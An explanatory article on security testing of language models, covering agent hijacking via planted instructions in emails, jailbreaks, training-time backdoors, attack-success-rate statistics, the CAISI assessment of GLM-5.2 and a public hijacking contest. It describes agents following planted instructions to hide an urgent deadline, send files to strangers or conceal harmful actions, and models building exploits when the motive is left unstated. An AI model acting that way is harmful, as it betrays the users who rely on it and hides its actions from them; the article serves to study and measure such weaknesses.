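# Security Testing of Language Models Before High-Stakes Use

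## What is tested, who tests it and how results are expressed

Security testing of a language model means attacking the model, with its owner's permission, to find out how easily someone could turn it against the people who rely on it. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hospitals, ministries and armed forces now give them work in which a planted instruction can do serious harm. Testers borrow their methods and much of their vocabulary from computer security, where organisations have for decades hired hackers to break into their networks. But most attacks on a language model consist of ordinary sentences and contain no malicious code.

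### An agent that reads the mail

Suppose a ministry installs a model on a restricted network, connects it to staff mailboxes and has it write each official a summary every morning, with urgent items first. A model connected to tools that let it read mail, run code or act on websites for a user is called an agent. This agent will read everything that arrives in the mailboxes, including text from people who want to harm the ministry.

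Such a person can attack the agent by writing to it. Agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, so that it acts for the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to the ministry's. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One of the messages is a fake marketing email containing an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent follows the instruction, and the user gets a plausible summary that omits the deadline. The attacker needed no password, and on a restricted network would only need to plant the instruction in a document that somebody was bound to bring in.

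The trick works because a model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates commands from content. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language models to this design. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets a visitor type database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to send a database its commands and its data separately, but current agents generally have no such separation.

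The ministry must also worry about leakage, because its agent can see every mailbox and could forward the contents if hijacked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, tested this kind of attack in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), where one planted instruction told the agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Even without a hijacking, an official with a valid login might coax the agent into revealing a colleague's correspondence, the hidden instructions its developer wrote, or text the model memorised in training.

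In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. Jailbreaks are a major concern for a model that millions of people can use and that can provide a good deal of information about pathogens or malware, but perhaps a minor one for a mail summariser.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into the model during training, before the ministry switches the agent on. It appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase in an email, is present. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor for the same reason, since the model behaves well on everything the testers think of trying. A buyer cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor, because researchers have built some that survive both a customer's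 own adjustments and additional safety training. Looking for backdoors requires specialised methods, which the American TrojAI programme set out to develop.

### Resistance, safeguards and hacking skill

People use "security" to mean how well a model resists attack, how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it, or how capable it is at hacking. These are quite different questions, and a good answer to one is easily mistaken for a good answer to another.

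A security evaluation tests how well a model withstands attack. The attacker may be a third party whose victim is the user, as in tests of resistance, or the user, as in tests of safeguards. A test of hacking skill is instead a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. It does not require an attacker; testers give the model a practice target and count what it breaks.

A high hacking score is not evidence that a model can resist hijacking, because the two tests require different abilities. To do well at hacking, a model has to analyse programs, find flaws and write code that exploits them, all at the request of someone entitled to ask. To resist the fake marketing email, it has to recognise that the sender is not entitled to ask. The requested action is trivial, since any model can mark a message as read. A model that wrote excellent exploits but treated every sentence it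 read as a command would get a top hacking score and still fail soon after the ministry started using it. If anything, hacking skill makes such a failure worse, because an attacker who hijacks the model can use that skill.

The limited data available suggest that a buyer should not infer a model's resistance to attack from its general capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with how often attackers hijacked them. Models with better scores were hijacked slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. The comparison does not rule out a link, because it covers few models and a science test does not measure hacking.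 *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more capable models' safeguards tend to hold up a little better, but that the large improvements have come from companies deciding to put effort into the problem.

Evaluations of the same model can differ in what they test and what they find, as they did for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study by an outside evaluator, examined only the model's skill in attacking software and found it strong. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let users get help developing exploits, but that the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its type.

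Safeguards can be at the model level or the system level. For model-level safeguards, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. System-level safeguards are usually separate classifiers that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, and can often undo the trained refusals with a little further training. Testers therefore have to state which safeguards were in place during an attack. Government testers sometimes ask developers for a version with reduced safeguards to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

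The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In every system it tested, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For some models and some kinds of request, though, experts needed more and more time to find such a jailbreak, which helps defenders.

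### Threat models, benchmarks and red teams

No test covers every attacker, so testers begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can control. Vassilev and colleagues grade knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, through grey-box to black-box, where they know almost nothing. Things an attacker might control include the prompt, outside material that the model will read, the training data and the parameters.

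The ministry faces several such attackers. A stranger can plant text in a mailbox but knows little about the agent. If the ministry chose an open-weight model, though, the stranger can download a copy and practise attacks on it. A disgruntled official can question the agent directly, as often as they like. The company that supplied the model controlled its training. A test built around the stranger gives no assurance about the supplier, however many attempts it includes.

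Testing can partly show how much an attacker needs to know. CAISI staff, working with UK AISI, developed hijacking attacks in a simulated office, then tried them in simulated travel, banking and workplace-chat settings for which the attacks were not designed. The attacks worked there too, so an attacker may succeed with only a vague idea of the agent's environment.

The settings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich built. A benchmark is a standard set of test cases that anyone can run on any model, which makes models easy to compare. Each AgentDojo case pairs a legitimate task for the agent with a malicious task hidden in data the agent encounters, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. But benchmark attacks are usually fixed before the model under test exists, while real attackers adapt. CAISI and UK AISI raised the success rate from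 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for one model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that attacks a system with permission and keeps changing its approach until something works or the time runs out. The result need not be a number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that much red teaming serves as a kind of existence proof, turning up an example of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but how often the attack would work has to be measured separately.

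### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached their goal. These two shares can differ widely, and a press release could correctly use either. For example, if testers make 1,000 attempts spread over ten scenarios, and five attempts succeed, each in a different scenario, the rate is 0.5% of attempts or 50% of scenarios.

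Small rates per attempt are less comforting than they look. Suppose that each attempt on the ministry's agent succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. An attempt then fails with probability 0.98, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, which is about 0.13. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

In general, K attempts with success probability p give the attacker at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 2%, the attacker has better than even odds after 35 attempts and a 99% chance after 228. Emails cost almost nothing to send. Dziemian and colleagues make a related point about scale: an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low rate can amount to a real risk. (Most of those inputs are harmless, of course. The count that matters is of hostile ones.)

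If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and every one fails, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cut-off, so they find the upper limit on the true rate, p, by solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. The answer is very nearly 3/300. This is an example of the "rule of three", which states that after n failures and no successes, the data are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

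An agent that resisted all 300 test attacks may still have a true attack success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attacks violate these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the results too high and others too low.

For one thing, scenarios differ in how often attacks succeed. CAISI took five malicious tasks, on which single attempts against the 2024 Claude model had succeeded 57% of the time on average, and repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose to only 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, all 25 would have failed less than once in a billion cases. Some combinations of task and setting evidently almost never worked, and repetition helps little when the chance of success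 is close to zero. Suppose attacks succeed on 4% of attempts in one scenario and 0% in another. The average is 2%, as in the ministry's case, but after 100 attempts the attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success in the first scenario and no chance in the second. The average is then 49%, compared with 87% if both scenarios had a 2% success rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, but can shrink much more slowly when averaged over problems of very unequal difficulty.

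The formula can also understate an attacker's chances, because someone who sees why the tenth email failed will write a better eleventh. It can overstate them if the ministry's security staff notice ten odd messages and block the sender. If 300 attempts only reword a single idea, they are closer to one attempt than to 300. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the success rate of that idea only, and the next attacker may well use a different one.

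Repetition can also distort comparisons between tests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study had collected 392 answers to each harmful request with its own method and picked the most promising one, but had collected only one answer with the rival method. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an old open-weight model, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak and asked each harmful question 50 times with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best sophisticated method in another published comparison had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

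Another source of error is the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded, which may be a person but is often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system was clearly safer. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake, and few jailbreak studies report how the judge performed on each system separately.

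Lastly, averaging gives all successes equal weight. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than most of the tasks, but it is the most worrying. An attack success rate is easiest to interpret when reported with the threat model, the number of attempts allowed, the judge, and the results for each task.

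### Who tests, and who may see the results

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, it was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI remains the more convenient name, as the center did most of its published testing under it.

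The centre's duties have changed much less than its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to look for vulnerabilities and possible backdoors in the systems of America's adversaries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The mandate gives the centre no power to make a developer submit a model.

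The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House.

UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, has tested advanced models since November 2023. It examines what the models can do and how well their safeguards work, and it often works with CAISI.

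The US defence department takes part in testing largely as a customer that wants to know whether a tool is fit for its own clinics and offices. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the networks that carry secret US information. Its staff can therefore work with material that an ordinary laboratory is not allowed to hold.

Developers have the most complete access to the parameters, training data and usage records, but they also have an obvious interest in good results. Outside researchers usually have only the access any customer has, unless the model is open-weight or the developer makes an exception. The groups overlap considerably. For example, the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, who ran their tests through the security company Gray Swan AI, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and UK AISI.

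Classification partly determines who may see a test result. American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret when its release could damage national security. To read it, a person must have a security clearance for that level and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information.

Classification can apply to only some parts of a test. Testers may use secret questions on a model that anyone can buy. Officials may publish a score but keep secret the threshold it had to meet, or announce only that a test took place. There are often good reasons for this secrecy. An answer key for questions about weapons design would help people who want to build such weapons, and published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

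When a test is classified, fewer people can check the work or act on it. Engineers without clearance may learn that their model failed but not what it failed on, which makes the failure hard to fix. Outside statisticians cannot find out whether a reported rate counts one attempt or the best of 392, or how often the judge was wrong. Even unclassified results are not automatically published. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified by mandate, so anyone could lawfully read the reports, but only if the government releases them.

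## A government assessment of one model: GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The ministry with the mail agent could have downloaded it that day and run it on its own restricted network. CAISI could also download the model and test it without Z.ai's help. It finished testing on 8 July and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, when the model had been publicly available for a month. The assessment is the fullest public example of an official security evaluation of a language model.

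About half of the report covers GLM-5.2's capabilities. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests and also put GLM-5.2 ahead of the other open-weight models and four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

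The rest of the report covers security, on which Z.ai had published no results. CAISI tested how easily a third party could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2, and how readily the model helped users who wanted to do harm. The report does not describe any search for a backdoor, although CAISI's mandate covers backdoors in foreign systems.

### The simulated office

CAISI's hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, runs the model as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in this material for the agent to come across as it works. The attack is meant to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks, and it arrives in an email, a calendar event or a document, giving twelve combinations.

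CAISI collected 31 public attacks from the internet and, for each model and each combination of task and route, looked for the one that worked best. This is fairer than using the same attack on every model, because an attack written for one model may have no effect on another, and a real attacker would pick whatever works on the target.

CAISI chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. The reason is statistical. Suppose that all 31 attacks are equally good and that each hijacks the agent in 5% of scenarios. A tester tries each of them on 20 scenarios. Any one attack has about a 7.5% chance of succeeding three times or more, so the chance that at least one of the 31 does so is

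1 − 0.925^31 ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

The tester would then very probably report a success rate of 15% or higher for the best attack, at least three times the true rate. Retesting that attack on new scenarios removes the exaggeration.

The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a good result, but its strength depends on the number of scenarios tested, which CAISI does not state. By the rule of three, no successes in 120 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.5%, while no successes in 1,200 would lower that limit to 0.25%. The error bars in CAISI's chart do not resolve this uncertainty. They show the standard error, which the usual formula puts at zero whenever no attack succeeds, regardless of the number of scenarios.

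CAISI also reports only how often the attacker succeeded, not how often the agent finished the user's task. An agent that stopped working whenever it met an odd email would get a perfect score but be useless to the ministry. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, which eight countries and the European Commission used when they tested agents together. Under that rule, an agent that met a planted instruction failed if it carried out any part of the instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

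The biggest limitation is that all 31 attacks were old and already public, so any developer could have collected them and trained a model to ignore them. CAISI does not suggest that Z.ai did this, but a model that had only learned to recognise those 31 attacks would have scored as well as one that could distinguish its user's instructions from someone else's.

### Attacks fitted to the model

Testers fix static attacks in advance and revise adaptive attacks against the particular model under test. CAISI had learned how much this difference matters in its January 2025 hijacking study. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked much safer than its predecessor against older attacks, but attacks written for the upgraded model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. As with the 31 public attacks, CAISI measured the new ones on tasks that their writers had not used.

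In 2025, people wrote those attacks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a program that searches for strong attacks on a given model. A program is cheaper than a team of experts and can make the same number of attempts against every model, which makes the models easier to compare.

Each step of the search tests one candidate attack, after which CAISI recorded the success rate of the best attack so far. Suppose the best of the first ten candidates hijacks the agent in 20% of scenarios and the eleventh does so in 35%. The curve of recorded rates then rises to 35% at step eleven. This curve is more useful than a single rate because it shows how often an attacker can succeed with a given amount of effort. Luck greatly affects the search, so CAISI ran it five times from the start and plotted the median and the range containing the middle half of the results.

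GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more steps than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A buyer can only estimate the differences from a chart, because CAISI's appendix lists exact scores for nine capability benchmarks but none for hijacking.

The adaptive test was also narrow, covering only one of the twelve combinations of malicious task and route, and CAISI does not identify which. In the 2025 study, some tasks succeeded far more often than others on the same model, so the ranking might well be different for another task. The attacks also came from a single program, and other attackers may use different ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest among human attackers. CAISI concludes, with suitable caution, that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

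The adaptive result is the one for the ministry to plan around. The zero result applies to someone who copies an attack from the internet. An attacker who wanted to read a ministry's mail would try harder, and could practise on a downloaded copy of the model.

### Refusing a blunt request and building an exploit

In the safeguard tests, the attacker is the user. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, on subjects such as sabotage, malicious code and getting past common defences. Each was a single message with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI included the purpose because many hacking questions could also come from security professionals with good reasons to ask.

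GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests. CAISI then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model still refused most. Unlike for the hijacking test, CAISI does not mention using separate data to choose the jailbreak. If it chose the jailbreak and measured the results on the same requests, the model would look weaker than it is, so the low compliance rate is, if anything, more convincing.

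CAISI also measured how much useful detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but give a vague or confused answer. It did this by counting how many of the relevant keywords for each question appeared. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

The model did much worse at avoiding exploit development. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 capabilities the exploit demonstrates, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

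To test safeguards, CAISI gave the models ten of these tasks, with up to 300 turns on each, and counted the messages before the model refused or a filter intervened. GLM-5.2 did not refuse at any point in the ten tasks.

These two results are compatible. In the 30 blunt requests, the user states a malicious purpose, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. In the exploit tasks, the agent gets a program, a patch and a technical goal, with no malicious purpose stated. It compiles code, runs it, reads the crash report and tries again, and each step looks like ordinary debugging. An attacker who wants this kind of help only has to leave out the motive. CAISI similarly concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request is not framed as overtly malicious.

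Some wider evidence suggests that models are less careful when they act than when they talk. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises the trial described by Seah and colleagues, in which two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. In their best languages, the models behaved safely about 57% and 35% of the time. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks had produced pass rates of around 99%. Some of the new tasks were old chat questions that the testers had turned into orders, so "write instructions to do x" became "do x". However, the two exercises used different models and covered different topics, and the testers treat the gap as only a hint.

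It is less clear that GLM-5.2 should have refused the exploit tasks. Defenders also build exploits, to find out whether a flaw is serious and whether a patch works. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) relays a statement by Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered, after safeguards on American models had kept them from helping.

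The developer of a closed model can avoid this problem by choosing its customers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic, their employer, at first gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to defenders it trusted. Z.ai cannot do this with GLM-5.2, because anyone can download it. It has to train the model to follow one policy for all users, and that policy seems to be to refuse people who say they are criminals.

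GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results measure how willing the models were to help but not how useful their help was.

All the safeguard figures are also lower bounds on how much the model could be misused, because CAISI tested only misuse through prompts. It did not test copies of the model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, for instance by altering the parameters ("abliteration").

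### How the set-up shapes the scores

CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards on in some tests and off in others. To measure the models' full hacking ability, it used versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without system-level filters. Without these filters, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. A member of the public attempting the same tasks with Opus 4.8 would face the filters, while someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 would have the full ability that CAISI measured.

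For the hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, had no filters, only their training. The American advantage in the adaptive hijacking test may therefore come from better training, the filters or both. The comparison is right for a ministry that plans to run GLM-5.2 as it comes, but less informative for one that would add its own filters. CAISI does not list Mythos Preview, the strongest model at hacking in the capability tests, among the models in the security tests.

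CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it rented instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not see the questions, identify the tester or change the model during testing. The model would run in much the same way on a restricted network. But most people use models through an online service, which may add filters or hidden instructions. CAISI warns that results through such services could differ, especially for security and safeguards.

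CAISI also had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2's parameters, a 16-bit version and a rounded 8-bit version that takes half the memory. It used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its users. Rounding can worsen a model's performance, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. It reports no similar check for refusals or hijacking, where it had no published score to reproduce.

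On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that only tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

Several of the test sets are private, including HijackEval and the two collections of harmful requests. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming benchmark that no developer could have trained on, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Keeping the hijacking test private guards against similarly inflated scores, but it also means that outsiders cannot look at the scenarios, repeat the test or see what counted as a hijacking.

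The governments in the joint exercise set out to study how much such choices usually matter, after earlier rounds had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The new results were more mixed. In the part of the exercise on hacking skill, testers ran two open models on two benchmarks and varied the settings. Increasing the randomness made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task and changing a single tool or prompt each produced almost no extra successes. Because the testers used only two models and few variations, they could easily have missed moderate effects.

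It found that between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed involved a bug in the test environment. In the part on fraud and leaks, two language models acted as judges and disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time. For most languages, the judges were too lenient. CAISI also used language models to decide whether GLM-5.2 had complied with a harmful request, so CAISI's safeguard figures depend on similar judges.

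A much larger effect appeared when Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that governed whether the model was given its own earlier reasoning at each turn and whether it was told to reason at all. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, overtaking GLM-5.2's, which rose to 3.37. The institute could not say which of the three changes was responsible.

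CAISI had kept the model's earlier reasoning available in its GLM-5.2 tests, as Z.ai recommends, and the 21.4% it measured on ExploitBench is close to the institute's corrected score. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI and Z.ai also each reported a score for GLM-5.3. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. Z.ai used different agent software and pooled everything the model achieved over three rounds, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The table converts all the scores to percentages.

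| Tester and set-up | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings, one attempt | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings, one attempt | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI, early July 2026 | 21.4% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, late July 2026 | 24% | – |
| Z.ai, pooled over three rounds | – | about 54% |
| CAISI, best of three attempts | – | about 61% |

Apart from the failed first run, the scores for each model are fairly close together. That run is worrying because a more hurried tester might have published it. A bad set-up usually makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers can spot this error in a capability evaluation when the score is implausibly low, but in a hijacking test, an agent that barely works also fails to carry out the attacker's instructions, so it looks very secure.

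### The assessments before and after

CAISI had published a comparable evaluation of another Chinese developer's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

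The 12-fold difference is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The ratio would be the same whether attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the agent and 1% against its rivals, or 96% and 8%. A ministry might be able to accept a 12% success rate for attacks, but certainly not 96%.

The summary is also strongly political in tone. It quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The GLM-5.2 report is much drier and calls the model's record on security and safeguards "mixed". Its finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well is easier to believe because it comes from a government office whose job includes finding weaknesses in Chinese models, and which has little reason to flatter one.

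GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, while R1-0528 complied with them under a single common one. This difference is weak evidence that Chinese models in general improved a great deal in nine months, because the two models come from different companies and CAISI does not say that the requests were the same. The GLM-5.2 report offers a better comparison. For that report, CAISI tested models from several Chinese developers side by side, and GLM-5.2 stood out from the others, which suggests that Z.ai did something its competitors had not.

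The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 23 July 2026, before the weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The assessment contains no hijacking test, so the ministry cannot use it to judge whether Kimi K3 would be a safer choice than GLM-5.2 for reading mail.

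Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, and made the weights public two weeks later. On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment of the new model's hacking skill, ranking it first among open-weight models. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of exploit, which generally means running code of the attacker's choice, on 8 of the 41 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 had reached it on none, and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The 41 tasks cost about $680 in total. The institute cautions that the vulnerabilities were already known and that it tested V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser.

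Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the finding is consistent with what CAISI saw when it asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

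## A public competition to hijack AI agents

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with old attacks from the internet and with a search program. Another way to find attacks is to pay people for them. In late 2025 the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan AI offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking agents that ran on 13 leading models. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. UK AISI and several developers sponsored the contest and helped design its scenarios, and CAISI helped with the analysis. Dziemian and colleagues reported the results in March 2026. The fake marketing email that made an agent hide a deadline was one of their scenarios.

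### What counted as a success

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, banking or managing health appointments. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Contestants saw the conversation so far and the exact harmful action they had to make the agent take, then wrote text for one marked spot, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The agent had one turn to respond. Each contestant saw the models under random aliases, which made it hard to single out one company's products.

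Contestants could try as often as they liked and submit an attempt for judging when it looked promising. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply to the user. The reply had to conceal both the planted instruction and the harmful action.

Because of the concealment rule, the published rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. An agent that sent the ministry's files to a stranger and then told the official would count as having resisted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an official rate of 0.5%, but only about 24% of its harmful actions passed the concealment test, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.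 Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the official measure, but about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone. If the ministry is mainly worried about leaked files, the comparison of harmful actions is more useful.

### The spread between models

Contestants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates differed most between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. Across all models, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Contestants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, so these successes were 12.8% of submissions.

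The best model, Opus 4.5, looks much less secure when results are counted by scenario. Only one attempt in 200 worked against it, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, or 35%. Attacks beat Gemini at least once in every scenario.

Models' resistance to attack correlated only weakly with their science scores. Within one company's range, however, the stronger models did better. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. A buyer might therefore gain some security by choosing a stronger model from the same company, but the most capable model from another company is not necessarily safer.

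Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents with tools, the type most like the ministry's, compared with 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini was an exception, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against the 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, practically none worked on Opus and about 1% worked on Sonnet.

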